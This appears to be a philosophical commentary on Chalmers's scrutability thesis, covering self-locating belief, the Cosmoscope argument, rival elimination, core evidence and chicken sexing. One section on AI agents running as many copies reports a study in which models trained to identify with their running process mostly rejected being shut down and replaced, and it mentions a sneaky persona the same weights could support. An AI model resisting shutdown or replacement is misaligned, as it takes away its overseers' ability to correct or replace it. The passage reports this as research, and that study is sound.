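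A mirror world has two halves, each an exact reflection of the other. Anna lives in one half and her counterpart in the other, and "my heart is on the left" is true for both of them. The counterpart's heart is on the side Anna calls "right", but the counterpart learned the word "left" in a reflected community, which uses it for the side where people have their hearts.

If there is a further fact about which counterpart Anna is, as a critic might insist, it is hard to say what truth PQTI is missing. The obvious candidates are "I am me" and "I am in this cycle", and Anna can know both trivially.

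A shared description is acceptable only when no more specific one is available. Suppose two cycles match exactly until tomorrow, when a coin lands heads in one and tails in the other. "I will see heads" is then true for only one of two people who have been exactly alike so far. D1 must therefore include the result of the toss, which it can do because P covers all of time.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

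Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004) concerns people who have matching experiences in different situations. Dr. Evil is on the Moon, preparing to destroy the Earth. He receives a message that the Earth's defenders have made a duplicate of him, Dup, who is in a replica of the lunar station and has experiences exactly like his. The message says that they will torture Dup unless Dup surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be Dup as Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender.

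If D1 describes only the experiences the two men share, "I am on the Moon" does not follow, because Dup also fits D1. But unlike Anna's counterparts, the two men have different surroundings, so D1 can describe Dr. Evil's, and his location then follows. He cannot find out that this D1 is true of him, but a base may contain truths that nobody can learn.

The case is thus no counterexample to the thesis about PQTI, and it helps to show why I is needed. If Elga is right, Dr. Evil's credences should be

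cr(I am on the Moon | PQT) = 1/2 and cr(I am on the Moon | PQTI) = 1.

An argument like Elga's for the value of 1/2 uses a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. Researchers toss it while Al sleeps, and duplicate him whatever the result. When he wakes up, his credence in heads, given that he is Al, should be 0.1. So he should consider "tails, and I am Al" nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al".

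Now suppose the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up should arguably still have a credence of 0.1 in heads. This suggests that "tails, and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". So, given tails, he should consider himself equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

Someone could reject the second step and hold that Dr. Evil's evidence supports no exact credence. The case for including the indexical truths (I) would still hold, because it requires only that PQT leave his location open.

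### An agent that runs as many copies

Software routinely has duplicates. A company can run thousands of copies of a large language model, all with the same weights (the numbers the model acquires in training). Suppose D1 is "a system that runs weights W". A copy could then derive "I have seventy billion weights", because this is true of every copy, but not "Anna is instructing me", because Bob is instructing another copy.

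Describing the hardware is not a reliable solution, because one chip can process several conversations at once, and successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California (Beckmann and Butlin 2026, *Where is the Mind?*).

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, first posted in November 2025, that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not to abstract models or pieces of hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a thread as a series of model instances in which each is the successor of the one before. One instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history as its own context. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares such an entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting although no single machine realises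 it.

If "I" refers to a thread, D1 could describe the thread's text and the physical source of its input. The text alone may not be enough, since two copies can receive the same prompt. Like Dr. Evil and Dup, neither copy could then tell from its own context which one it was, although a description of the keyboards and cables would distinguish them.

Threads can also branch. If a system sends the same history to two instances, Chalmers's definition makes both successors, so two threads share a past. Suppose that before the split the agent writes "I will finish the report", and only one branch finishes it. It is unclear whether the sentence is true, and no description of the machines would settle this without a decision about what "I" refers to at a branching point.

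Other accounts of the individual would give different answers. On the virtual instance view, which Beckmann and Butlin prefer to the thread view, a new individual begins when a conversation switches to a different model. "I promised Anna a summary" might then be false after the switch, though it would be true of the thread. Birch, whom they also discuss, thinks no entity lasts from one processing step to the next, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the steps.

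Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also draws on its earlier internal processing. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the token (a word or part of a word) after the 101st draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. These links are a good reason to think the steps form a connected process, but they don't help tell duplicates apart, since copies with the same weights and transcript would have matching links.

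Congdon doubts that a thread must have a stable character, since a user can tell the model to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. *The Pando Problem* likewise notes that the same weights could support both the polite assistant Claude and a sneaky character called "Fraud". If "I" refers to a character, D1 also has to describe a pattern of behaviour.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how much the choice affects models' answers. They trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, excluding anything that expressed a preference or intention. They then asked each model whether another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences was itself. They also asked whether the model approved of a plan to shut it down and give its work to a substitute. The table shows averages over the five models.

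| What "I" refers to | Says the identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| The weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| The goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| The preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |

The trained referent works much like a D1. A model trained to identify with its weights mostly accepts shutdown if the same weights continue elsewhere, but a model trained to identify with its running process mostly does not. Hao and Ho used only hypothetical choices and one training run per variant, so the results do not establish how such models would act. They also do not show which referent is correct, since training could install any of them.

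### Time after a pause, and goals that mention "me"

Suppose an operator saves an agent's state on Tuesday, with "the report is due today" in its memory, and restores it on Friday. If the agent reinterprets "today" after being restored, it will think the report is due on Friday. If it has stored "today is Tuesday" as a fixed fact, it will get the deadline right but the present day wrong.

Prosser (2005, *Cognitive Dynamics and Indexicals*) thinks Frege was partly right that people can keep an indexical thought by changing the word, for example from "today" to "yesterday". His reason is that one way of thinking of the day can stay the same while another changes with the word. An agent restored from a saved state can make the right change only if it learns how much time has passed. The saved state is the same whether the pause lasted a second or a year, so the agent needs a clock or other new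 evidence to find the right D2.

*Digitalizing Uncertain Information* (2025) proposes giving an information system a sign that refers to the system itself at the present moment. The system could then represent "me, now", but would still need D1 and D2 to find itself in an impersonal description of the world.

"The person instructing me" depends on both D1 and D2. If D1 fits every copy with the same weights, thousands of people fit the phrase. Different people may also give instructions at different times within one thread, so the agent needs D2 to identify who is instructing it now.

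Some goals, such as "nobody dies of malaria", contain no indexicals. An agent could state such a goal in a new description of the world without D1 or D2, but would need them to act on it, just as Perry had to realise that the torn sack was his own. Goals such as "do what the person instructing me wants", "stop when my operator tells me to" and "finish by the end of today" cannot be stated correctly without D1 or D2. If an agent replaced "me" in the first of these goals with "a system that runs weights W", it could count the goal as achieved when another copy obeyed a stranger.

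## The Cosmoscope and the argument built on it

PQI would be far too long for anyone to read, and most of it would be about particles, so it is hard to judge what a person could work out from it. To make this easier, Chalmers imagines a device called a Cosmoscope, which stores the information in PQI and displays it in a form people can use. Chalmers (2010) lectured on the resulting argument at Oxford, and *Constructing the World* has a chapter on the device, "Adventures with a Cosmoscope".

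Notes from a workshop on the book, Laub's *Impressions and Links* (2013), list the device's five parts:

- A supercomputer stores the information and does any calculations.
- A zoom tool uses P to show how matter is distributed in any region of space and time.
- A virtual reality device reproduces the experiences that Q describes, so that the user knows directly what they are like.
- A "you are here" marker conveys the indexical truths in I.
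- A simulator shows which physical states and experiences would have resulted if circumstances had been different.

Suppose a user in London wants to know who Jack the Ripper was, which is one of Laub's examples. The marker shows her where and when she is. She can follow the streets around her back to 1888, find the murders in Whitechapel, and watch where the killer goes after each one. She can then reproduce his neighbours' experiences to hear what they call him. Because P covers all of time, she can look up the winner of a future World Cup in the same way.

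The user has to be able to think while the device reproduces someone else's experiences. *Unscrutable Morality* (Hunt 2020) describes two ways the device might work. An "engrossed" user who explored what it was like to be Agamemnon in battle would have exactly Agamemnon's experiences and no access to her own memories and beliefs. An "unengrossed" user would remain aware that she was sitting in a basement. Chalmers's suggestion is closer to the second. He notes that states such as anger or stupor can interfere with reasoning, and proposes that the device makes the user imagine experiences without having them.

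Hunt objects that if people learn moral truths through their emotions, neither kind of user could learn all moral truths. For example, someone who imagines another person's righteous anger may feel admiration instead. The objection does not affect the Cosmoscope argument, which sets moral truths aside. To learn a nonmoral truth, such as whether a witness saw a red coat, it is enough to imagine what the witness saw.

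### Two modes and no labels

In empirical mode, the user takes the display to show her own world, as she would with a telescope, and forms beliefs about that world. In conditional mode, she only supposes that the display is accurate and asks what is true if it is. In the same way, someone can read a detective novel and conclude that if things happened as described, the butler did it, without believing that there was a butler. According to deRosset, one reason to prefer the conditional mode is that a world where someone has a Cosmoscope may be physically very different from ours.

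In either mode, the device needs no concepts or language of its own. The zoom tool shows an arrangement of matter without labeling it "lake" or "murder". If it did label it, the user could read off the answers, and the thought experiment would show nothing about what follows from PQI. Watson (2013), in *Emergence and Cosmic Hermeneutics*, points out that the device does everything for the user except tell her whether a sentence is true. She has to supply the concepts and make the judgment.

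The display will include words, because the world does, so the user can look at police files and overhear conversations. This is legitimate because the device presents the files only as ink on paper, and the user has to interpret them and decide whether to trust whoever wrote them. P does not include colours, so a picture drawn from P alone would have to use artificial ones, as an infrared photograph does. To show how a lake looks, the device must also use Q.

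For example, Watson imagines saying "the dog is hungry" at home. The Cosmoscope's user can find out which dog he had in mind and how people in his community use "dog" and "hungry". She can then see the dog, imagine what it is feeling, and judge whether the sentence is true.

This kind of interpretive task was already called "cosmic hermeneutics", after the title of Horgan's *Supervenience and Cosmic Hermeneutics* (1984). In *Herméneutique cosmique* (2000), McLaughlin explains that Horgan used "cosmic number crunching" to mean calculating the motions of all bodies, as Laplace's demon does. Cosmic hermeneutics is the further project of working out all the facts from a limited class of them.

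McLaughlin asks what else a demon would need for this project if it knew all the physical facts and those facts determined all the others. The demon would have to know that the world contains nothing more than the physical facts require, and also who and where the demon itself was. These additions correspond to T and I. It would also need the concepts to understand every claim, and it seems to need identities such as "water is H2O", because people can know these only through experience.

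It seems that a Cosmoscope user could work out such identities for herself. In a passage that Watson quotes, Chalmers admits that a display of some watery liquid made of H2O would not be enough, because the device might be showing a distant planet and the water on our own planet might be XYZ. The marker solves this problem because the user can find the lakes and rivers around her and check what they contain.

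### The argument

Chalmers's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every ordinary truth is scrutable from a Cosmoscope.
2. Whatever is scrutable from a Cosmoscope is also scrutable from PQI.
3. Therefore, every ordinary truth is scrutable from PQI.

An ordinary truth is a positive truth about the everyday or scientific macroscopic world. Chalmers sets aside mathematical, mental, moral, modal and metaphysical truths for separate treatment. He restricts the argument to positive truths because the device does not contain T, and without T the user could not rule out ghosts.

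"Scrutable from a Cosmoscope" means scrutable from what the device displays. This can be any of the three kinds of scrutability: inferential, conditional or a priori. The argument therefore has three readings, and a defence of the premises on one reading may not work on another.

The argument may look circular on any reading, because the display contains only the information in PQI and the first premise therefore seems to claim the same thing as the conclusion. If the second premise is right, the two claims are very close, but people may still find the first premise easier to judge. Someone who cannot tell from two equations whether they have a common solution may see it at once from their graphs, although the graphs add no information. The Cosmoscope is useful in the same way if the display adds nothing to PQI and if we can trust our judgments about what a user could conclude from it.

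### Whether the display adds anything

Chalmers defends the second premise by saying that the device only does calculating and imagining that an ideal reasoner could do herself. Given the positions of the molecules in a lake and the laws that connect physical states with experiences, she could calculate how the lake would look from the shore and then imagine it.

One possible difference concerns recognition. Most people can recognise a friend from a photograph but not from a list of measurements of the friend's face. An ideal reasoner, however, could use the measurements to form an accurate mental image and recognise the friend from that.

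A more serious difference concerns unfamiliar experiences. If Q describes what it is like for a bat to perceive by sonar, a Cosmoscope could give a human user some idea of the experience, but a sentence about it would mean little to someone who lacked the concept. Chalmers's idealization covers this case because it requires the reasoner to have every concept in the base already. Hunt reports that Chalmers holds that having one concept never prevents anyone from having another, so a single reasoner could have them all. The second premise is plausible for such a reasoner, but the Cosmoscope can make PQI seem more accessible to ordinary people than it is.

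At the workshop Laub attended, the philosopher Mark Wilson made the related complaint that appeals to Cosmoscopes overlook the difficulties people face when they apply concepts in real life, and underestimate how delicate and irregular real arguments are. This does not refute either premise, since both concern ideal reasoning. But it is a reason for caution about the first premise, because nobody has ever used a Cosmoscope, and one can easily imagine a successful search without noticing a step that would fail. deRosset similarly wishes that Chalmers had worked through more particular test cases.

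### What the user can conclude

deRosset's own test case is whether it will be hotter here tomorrow than today. A user who knows that the temperature of a fluid is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules can have the device compare the two days. If she does not know this, she can look over the shoulders of the scientists who discovered it and either follow their reasoning or have the computer check it. The scientists' evidence put them in a position to know what temperature is, so it should do the same for her. He thinks that the thought experiment makes the conditional version plausible for a great many truths, perhaps all.

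The conditional reading is also the easiest to defend because the user may rely on what she already knows, such as what lakes look like and how scientists work, and only has to suppose that the display is accurate. It therefore does not matter that our world contains no Cosmoscope.

Watson points out that the user has to zoom to the right level to find chairs and elephants, and that nothing in the arrangement of particles makes a chair a more obvious object than half a chair or a pair of elephants. He thinks she must rely on our interests and on how things look to us. This matters for Watson's question of which things are fundamental, but it does little to weaken the Cosmoscope argument. The user starts with a sentence such as "there is a chair in the kitchen" and has the concept of a chair, so she already knows what to look for. She can also use Q to find out how kitchens look to people.

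The a priori reading needs much more support. Watson observes that using the device seems partly empirical, because the user looks at the display and perceives what follows. But looking at the display may not make her justification empirical. When someone reads a proof on paper, her eyesight helps her follow it but is not part of her justification for the theorem. In conditional mode, the display similarly shows the user what to suppose, and she could in principle imagine it instead.

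Her background knowledge is harder to set aside. Anyone we imagine using the device has spent years among lakes, chairs and other people, and has learned to prefer simple explanations. When she concludes that a displayed region contains a lake, or that no caloric fluid carries the effects of molecular motion, we cannot tell from the thought experiment whether she relied only on her understanding of the words or also on what she has learned from experience. By itself, the thought experiment supports the conditional version of the first premise but does not settle whether the a priori version is true. Chalmers accepts that the a priori version needs further arguments, which he gives in his next chapter.

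### Incomplete Cosmoscopes

On the inferential reading, the user must learn what the device displays, so she has to use it in empirical mode. A complete Cosmoscope, which contains all of PQI, then leads to the same paradoxes as Laplace's demon, because it would have to show the user her own future, and she could try to prevent it.

The problem does not depend on free will. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael holds that machines designed to act contrary to any revealed prediction of their behaviour are physically possible. Suppose someone points a camera at the Cosmoscope's screen and connects it to a lamp through a circuit. The circuit keeps the lamp off at noon if the screen shows it on then, and turns it on if the screen shows it off, so whatever the screen shows about the lamp at noon will be false.

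In conditional mode, the device avoids this problem as the demon does, by being in a different world from the one it displays. A lamp in the displayed world therefore cannot react to the device's screen. It also doesn't matter that a complete Cosmoscope might need infinite storage in our world, as Chalmers notes.

For the inferential reading, Chalmers can use an incomplete Cosmoscope, which leaves out information about itself, its user and whatever they might affect. The argument must then be limited to nonlocal truths, those about the rest of the world. If nothing travels faster than light, switching on the device today cannot affect how the dinosaurs died, what happened in Whitechapel in 1888 or what happens in a distant galaxy this week, but it might well affect next week's news in the user's own city.

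The restriction also excludes Fitchian truths, even some that seem to concern only the distant past. For example, "nobody will ever find out who Jack the Ripper was" would become false if a user identified him. By contrast, "Jack the Ripper was left-handed", if true, would remain true whatever she discovered.

The second premise has to change as well. A user in empirical mode can come to know that a Cosmoscope exists, but this does not follow from PQI, because our world has no Cosmoscope. She also knows only the nonlocal part of PQI. The inferential version of the argument therefore establishes, at most, that nonlocal ordinary truths are scrutable from the nonlocal part of PQI. This result is substantial because it covers most of history and astronomy, but it does not cover truths about Anna's lake while she is using the Cosmoscope beside it.

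### The objection from counterfactuals

Another objection to the first premise is that people often find things out by acting and seeing what happens, which a user who can only watch cannot do. Suppose a wall would sound hollow if someone knocked on it, but nobody ever does. A record of everything that actually happens will not include the knock. The user can still zoom in and see the empty space behind the plaster, but other cases are harder.

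If the Cosmoscope showed only actual events, its user might have less to go on than a person at the scene. Whether a vase is fragile seems to depend on what would happen if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Whether a buried emerald is green arguably depends on how it would look to someone in daylight. An explorer can find out whether a cave contains a painting by going in, and her knowledge will partly depend on what she would have seen if the cave had been empty.

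The simulator answers this objection. The user can specify that the vase falls one metre onto a stone floor, and the device shows whether it shatters. She can have it bring the emerald into daylight and reproduce the experience of someone looking at it, or have an explorer enter the cave with and without a painting. These simulations do not go beyond PQI, because P and Q include counterfactuals about physical states and experiences.

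As with the match that was never struck, the user still has to decide which possible falls are relevant. If the vase breaks in nearly all the normal ones, she can conclude that it is fragile. If the outcome depends on tiny details of the fall, it may be indeterminate whether the vase would have broken. In that case she doesn't need to settle the question, because the argument requires only that she be able to work out truths.

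A single counterfactual can also mislead a Cosmoscope user. The philosopher Mark Johnston described a chameleon that is green in the dark but would turn red just before anyone could see it. A user who relied only on how it would look under a light would get its colour wrong. With a Cosmoscope, however, she can examine the skin, see that the light would trigger a change, and simulate how the same skin would look if it did not change. She can also vary the circumstances as often as she likes, and does not need to define "green" or "fragile" by any one test.

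The drawback of this reply is that it makes the argument depend on the counterfactuals in the base. In deRosset's description of the simulator, the user specifies a physical set-up and the device calculates what the laws imply about it. If the laws and a full enough description of the set-up always determine the result, the simulator needs few separate counterfactual truths. Otherwise, someone who wants to derive all ordinary truths from actual events and laws alone cannot use the Cosmoscope argument as it stands.

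## The arguments from elimination and from knowability

Chalmers gives two more arguments that every ordinary truth is scrutable from PQI, neither of which depends on imagining a device. In the argument from elimination, he claims that PQI conflicts with every way in which an ordinary truth might have been false. He also argues from knowability that PQI already provides the evidence that lets people know ordinary truths.

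### Eliminating the rivals

Chalmers and Jackson gave an early form of the elimination argument in 2001. Let M be "there is water in front of me", as Anna might say it beside her lake. A rival of M is any hypothesis on which M is false. If PQI conflicts with every rival, someone who supposes PQI has no remaining alternative to M.

Chalmers and Jackson add the information in stages. From Q and I, Anna can work out what all her experiences are like, from birth to death. As in everyday life, these experiences are some guide to her surroundings, since an experience as of a large object is a reason to think that one is there. If phenomenalism is true, Q is enough, because truths about actual and possible experiences imply every other truth. Otherwise, her experiences leave open many rival hypotheses about her surroundings. She could be hallucinating, the people who taught her about lakes could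 have lied, or a generalisation from her past could fail here. Her experiences are also no guide to most of the places she never visits.

P closes most of these gaps, because it settles how matter is arranged, how it moves and what it is made of. P and Q together also settle how each body would look, feel and taste. A reasoner can then test the rivals of M against the lake's appearance, behaviour, composition and relation to Anna.

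| Rival hypothesis | What conflicts with it |
|---|---|
| Anna is hallucinating the lake | A large body of matter lies where she seems to see one, and it causes her experience |
| The lake is a sheet of painted glass | Its molecules slide past one another, and it flows and splashes |
| The lake holds clear alcohol | It consists of H2O |
| It consists of H2O, but water is another compound, XYZ | The rain, rivers and seas around Anna also consist of H2O |
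| All of this H2O is on some distant planet | The indexical truths place Anna beside this lake |

To survive, a rival would have to make M false without changing any of these facts. Chalmers and Jackson find no such rival. They think the same method would settle whether a lump of metal is gold or whether a creature is alive.

One objection, which they attribute to Alex Byrne, is that nobody can tell what P implies, because nobody has a completed physics. They reply that the argument needs only that P implies truths about where matter is, how it moves and what it is made of. If a theory did not imply these, we would be unlikely to call it a complete physics.

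The method does not eliminate every rival of every truth. Suppose a reasoner has P, T and I but not Q, and wants to know whether Anna is having an experience of blue. One rival is that Anna's brain is exactly as P describes, but she has a different experience or none. Chalmers and Jackson accept that the method does not eliminate this rival, and that an argument from physics to experience would have to rest on quite different considerations. This counts in the method's favour. It gives no easy proof of a claim that dualists and many materialists reject, so its users cannot simply derive whatever they hope to.

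### Three suspicious trees

Some rivals seem harder to eliminate than alcohol or painted glass. Let M now be "there is a tree in front of me", and suppose M is true.

One rival hypothesis is that the tree is a fake. P conflicts with this hypothesis if the fake would be plastic, since a plastic tree has no living cells and has never grown. A better fake might match a real tree cell for cell, but then it is doubtful that it is a fake at all. If a real tree must also have grown in the right way, P covers that too, because it includes the object's whole history.

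Another rival comes from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imagined planet where everything seems as it does here but the lakes hold XYZ instead of water. Twin Earth might also have plants that look just like our trees but are different inside. If the thing in front of Anna were one of these and the trees around her were not, P would show the difference. But if everything that she and her community have ever called a "tree" has the same inner make-up, she cannot sensibly wonder whether all these things are mere twins of trees, because they are what her word applies to. The case may be unclear if half the forest is of each kind. PQI would still describe both halves completely, so any remaining question would be about the concept of a tree.

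A ghostly tree would not affect P or Q, so only the that's-all clause, T, excludes it. Heck notes that the easy repair is to include T from the start.

The last rival hypothesis is that there are atoms but no trees. Some metaphysicians hold that particles never make up anything larger, so the garden contains only particles in a tree-shaped arrangement. They agree with everyone else about where each particle is and how the garden looks.

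One of Chalmers's answers is to exclude metaphysical truths from the ordinary ones, and the contents list of *Constructing the World* puts ontological truths among the hard cases that he treats separately. This is not very satisfying by itself, because "there is a tree in front of me" looks like an ordinary truth. His better answer is that P already conflicts with the rival, because P includes physical truths about larger things. One of them might be that there is an object twelve metres high with a certain shape and mass. According to the rival, there is no such object.

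A critic can reply that this puts the disputed objects into the base instead of deriving them. With the smaller, microphysical base of 2001, the outcome depends on what ideal reasoning can show. If it can show that particles in such an arrangement always make up a tree, the rival is incoherent. If it can show that particles never make up anything, then "there is a tree", taken strictly, is false, and a scrutability thesis covers only truths. The argument fails only if trees exist in the strict sense and no reasoning from the particles could establish that they do. Even then, adding a principle about when particles make up a larger object would fill the gap and keep the base compact.

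### Why elimination aims at certainty

Anna's ordinary evidence makes it very probable that there is water in front of her, but it does not rule out the rival hypotheses. By contrast, Chalmers and Jackson hold that PQTI puts a reasoner in a position to know M conclusively.

The difference is easy to see with credences. Let H1, H2 and so on be rivals of M, no two of which can be true together, and suppose that they cover every way in which M could be false. Then

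cr(M | PQI) = 1 − (cr(H1 | PQI) + cr(H2 | PQI) + …).

Good evidence makes each term in the brackets small. Elimination makes each of them zero, because a hypothesis that conflicts with PQI cannot be true if PQI is. If every term is zero, the credence in M is 1. (As the example of the dart showed, zero credence is not enough by itself. The reasoner must also see that the rival and PQI cannot both be true.)

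This makes the argument easy to attack. A single coherent rival with a credence of 0.001 would refute the claim to certainty, however far-fetched it was, though M would still be scrutable in the weaker sense that requires only high credence. And since the list of rivals has no end, nobody can go through it one by one. Chalmers and Jackson remove rivals in groups:

- Full information about structure and behaviour removes illusions and hallucinations.
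- Information about all places and times removes hypotheses on which the past or future is unlike the present.
- Information about composition removes hidden differences inside things.
- Q removes differences in other people's minds.
- T and I remove extra things in the world and mistakes about one's own place in it.

The list is persuasive, but the reason for thinking it complete is that nothing else comes to mind. So the best evidence against the argument would be a rival that belongs to none of these groups.

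### From what people can know to what they cannot

The argument from knowability starts with successful investigation. It has three premises:

1. For any subject, every ordinary truth is either knowable or unknowable.
2. Every knowable ordinary truth is scrutable from PQI.
3. If every knowable ordinary truth is scrutable from PQI, then every unknowable one is too.

It follows that every ordinary truth is scrutable from PQI. The first premise is a matter of logic, not the claim that all truths are knowable, which Fitch's argument seems to refute. In his introduction, Chalmers calls the scrutability thesis a "cousin" of that claim, and the third premise lets him do without the claim itself.

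Chalmers defends the third premise by asking why an ordinary truth might be unknowable for someone. He thinks there are only two possible obstacles, one of which is remoteness. Anna cannot find out what a certain dinosaur ate one morning because she was born too late, but someone who had been there could have watched it eat. On Heck's account of the defence, which truths a given subject can know is highly contingent, and the idealization lets Chalmers ignore such differences. Anna's distance from the dinosaur does not affect how truths about its breakfast relate to truths about matter and experience. If "there is water in front of me" is scrutable from PQI, it would be strange if "the dinosaur ate ferns" were not.

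The other obstacle is a Fitchian effect, in which investigating a truth would make it false. For example, if nobody ever enters a certain cave, anyone who went in to check would make it false that nobody ever enters it. A reasoner avoids this effect by only supposing the base. Someone who supposes PQI can trace the path of every human body and find that none of them enters the cave.

Vagueness may be a further obstacle. Timothy Williamson holds that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, and that nobody can know what it is. If he is right, some sentence of the form "this pile is just large enough to be a heap" is true and unknowable, although the pile is neither remote nor Fitchian. Full information about every grain does not seem to help. Chalmers treats vagueness separately as another hard case. Someone who denies exact boundaries can also say that such sentences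 are neither true nor false, so a reasoner misses no truth by failing to settle them.

### Core evidence

The second premise needs the most support. Roughly, if someone knows M, a Cosmoscope user can observe that person and the evidence they have. DeRosset adds that if nobody knows M but someone could have, the user can collect the evidence that person would have found.

Chalmers's own case depends on a more exact claim about evidence. He starts from what he calls core evidence, which his glossary divides into two kinds:

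- introspective evidence about one's own conscious experiences, and perhaps about intentional states such as beliefs;
- perceptual evidence about how primary and secondary qualities are distributed in one's surroundings.

Primary qualities are properties of space, time and mass, such as shape and motion. Secondary qualities are colours and their counterparts for the other senses, such as sounds and tastes. When Anna looks at the lake, her core evidence includes the way it looks to her and the fact that a wide, flat, grey-blue expanse is moving slightly in front of her, but not the fact that this is a lake.

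The Core Evidence Thesis is the claim that all knowledge rests on core evidence. Many philosophers reject it. They think, for example, that a person can see that there is a cat to her left without relying on any prior belief about shapes and colours. If so, some of her knowledge rests on perception with richer content than core evidence allows.

Chalmers therefore relies on a weaker claim, the Core Knowability Thesis, which holds that all knowable ordinary truths except Fitchian ones are knowable from core evidence. The person who sees the cat may know about it directly, as long as she could also have known about it from shapes, colours, sounds and movements. Similarly, a pupil may know Pythagoras's theorem only because a textbook states it, although she could have followed a proof of it.

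The comparison with proof is close to Chalmers's own. Heck reports that Chalmers pictures the full justification for a belief as a branching structure, with the belief at one end and a series of supporting claims behind it. The belief's empirical grounds are the points where its empirical support begins. The Core Knowability Thesis requires that every knowable ordinary truth have some such structure whose empirical starting points are all core evidence, even if nobody actually uses it.

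These starting points cannot include testimony. Suppose Bob tells Anna that the liquid in the lake is water. If his statement could serve as basic evidence, the word "water" would already be in the starting points, and the argument would not show whether truths about water follow from truths of other kinds. Testimony would also make knowability too easy to achieve, because an infallible oracle could tell people things for which no other evidence exists. Excluding it loses little, because Bob, or whoever informed him, must have found out in some other way, and that person's evidence is available instead. Anna can also treat Bob's statement as a series of sounds, which are core evidence. If she infers from his past behaviour that he is honest and knows about lakes, she can conclude that the liquid is water without taking his testimony as basic.

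### From core evidence to PQI

Heck reconstructs the path from the Core Knowability Thesis to the second premise. Suppose Anna could know M on the basis of core evidence.

1. If she had that evidence, she would be in a position to know M.
2. Perception supports further conclusions only by first supporting beliefs about what she perceives, such as that something round and red is nearby. These beliefs would support M just as well if she had acquired them in another way. So she could also infer M from the corresponding truths about experiences and about primary and secondary qualities.
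3. If she could infer M on learning these truths, she can know beforehand that if they hold, M holds.
4. PQI supplies these truths. Q covers the experiences, P covers the primary qualities, and truths about secondary qualities plausibly follow from P, Q and I together. So M is conditionally scrutable from PQI.

The third step uses a form of ordinary conditional proof. This form of proof has exceptions, because learning something can provide evidence that merely supposing it does not provide. The exceptions are unusual, though, and Heck doubts that the difference matters much in most cases.

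The fourth step is open to question because truths about colours or tastes may not follow from PQI. If they don't, Chalmers is willing to add truths about secondary qualities to the base, which would remain compact. If core evidence also includes introspective evidence about beliefs, PQI must imply truths about what people believe. Chalmers argues separately that it does.

deRosset finds a further difficulty in the case of caloric fluid, the imaginary nonphysical substance that would play the role of temperature better than molecular motion does. If there were such a fluid, it would be the usual cause of our sensations of heat, so we would perceive it, and its presence would count as a primary or secondary quality. The total absence of the fluid would then be among the truths about such qualities. But it is not clear that PQTI implies a priori that the fluid is absent. A defender could answer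 that feeling heat makes us aware of the heat and not of whatever substance causes it. That would make core evidence poorer, and would leave more work for the reasoning that leads from it to the nature of temperature.

### Chicken sexers, chairs and astronauts

The main objection to the Core Knowability Thesis is that people can recognise some things without being able to explain how. Philosophers' favourite example is the chicken sexer. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey 2002) describes experts who glance at the rear end of a day-old chick and just see whether it is male or female. One expert said of a difficult chick that there was "nothing there" but that he knew it was a cockerel. If he did know, it is hard to say which shapes or colours his knowledge was based on.

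Psychologists have studied how far explicit features can replace this skill. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed and observed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks in fifty years. They asked him to circle the critical region in a set of photographs. The region contained a pinhead-sized bump, which they noticed was convex in males and flat or concave in females.

They then showed 18 photographs, mostly of rare and difficult types, to people who knew nothing about chicks. The novices classified 60.5 per cent correctly, when guessing would have given 50. After about a minute with an instruction sheet that described the bump, they classified 84 per cent correctly. People who took the test twice without the sheet did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same photographs. The instruction also made the novices' mistakes more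 like the professionals'. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

Convexity is a spatial property, and therefore a primary quality, so this result fits the Core Knowability Thesis well. It also shows that someone's inability to name a feature is poor evidence that no feature is there. Experts may still use more than the shape of the bump. They are over 98 per cent accurate on real chicks, perhaps because they can press on the bump and watch it move.

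Horsey thinks the same holds for everyday recognition. Few people could say how they tell that something is a chair, yet they do it quickly and accurately. He argues that such judgments rest on separate cues even when they seem to be made at a single glance, and compares them with reading. In one series of experiments, people had to say whether a printed word named a flower, and they often accepted "rows", apparently because they had converted the letters into sounds. Yet fluent readers feel that they recognise whole words at once.

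Chalmers's reply concerns how people acquire the capacity, and it does not require that recognition depend on separate cues. The chick sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed learned by sorting live birds while experts checked the results. When experts disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to check its sex organs. The capacity therefore rests on evidence that chicks that look a certain way usually turn out to be male. A trainee may have forgotten all of this evidence or never have put it into words, but someone could know the general claim on the basis of it, and then infer from the look of a new chick that it is male. If no description fits the look, she can think of it as "this look", since her own experiences are part of her core evidence.

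Recognising astronauts by their suits is a simpler case. A television viewer who sees a figure in a bulky white suit may recognise it as an astronaut without conscious inference. She can do this only because she has learned that astronauts wear such suits, and her capacity would be unreliable in a city where most people wearing them were actors. Her knowledge can therefore also be based on the suit's shape and colour, together with a general belief about who wears such suits. She may have acquired that belief from captions and commentators, but then it depends on somebody else's observations.

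Seeing something as a chair works similarly. Children watch people sit on chairs and hear what adults call them. An ideal reasoner who knew an object's shape, what it could support and what people used it for could conclude that it was a chair, even if nothing looked like a chair to her at first glance.

Some capacities are not learned. If natural selection produced one because it helped our ancestors recognise dangerous animals, its reliability is no accident, and a reasoner can discover this from the history of the species. Capacities that are reliable only by luck pose a problem. Suppose someone has always had a feeling about which strangers are left-handed. The feeling is nearly always right, but neither her past nor her ancestors' past explains why. On some theories, reliability is enough for knowledge, so she knows that a stranger is left-handed even though none of her evidence supports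 it.

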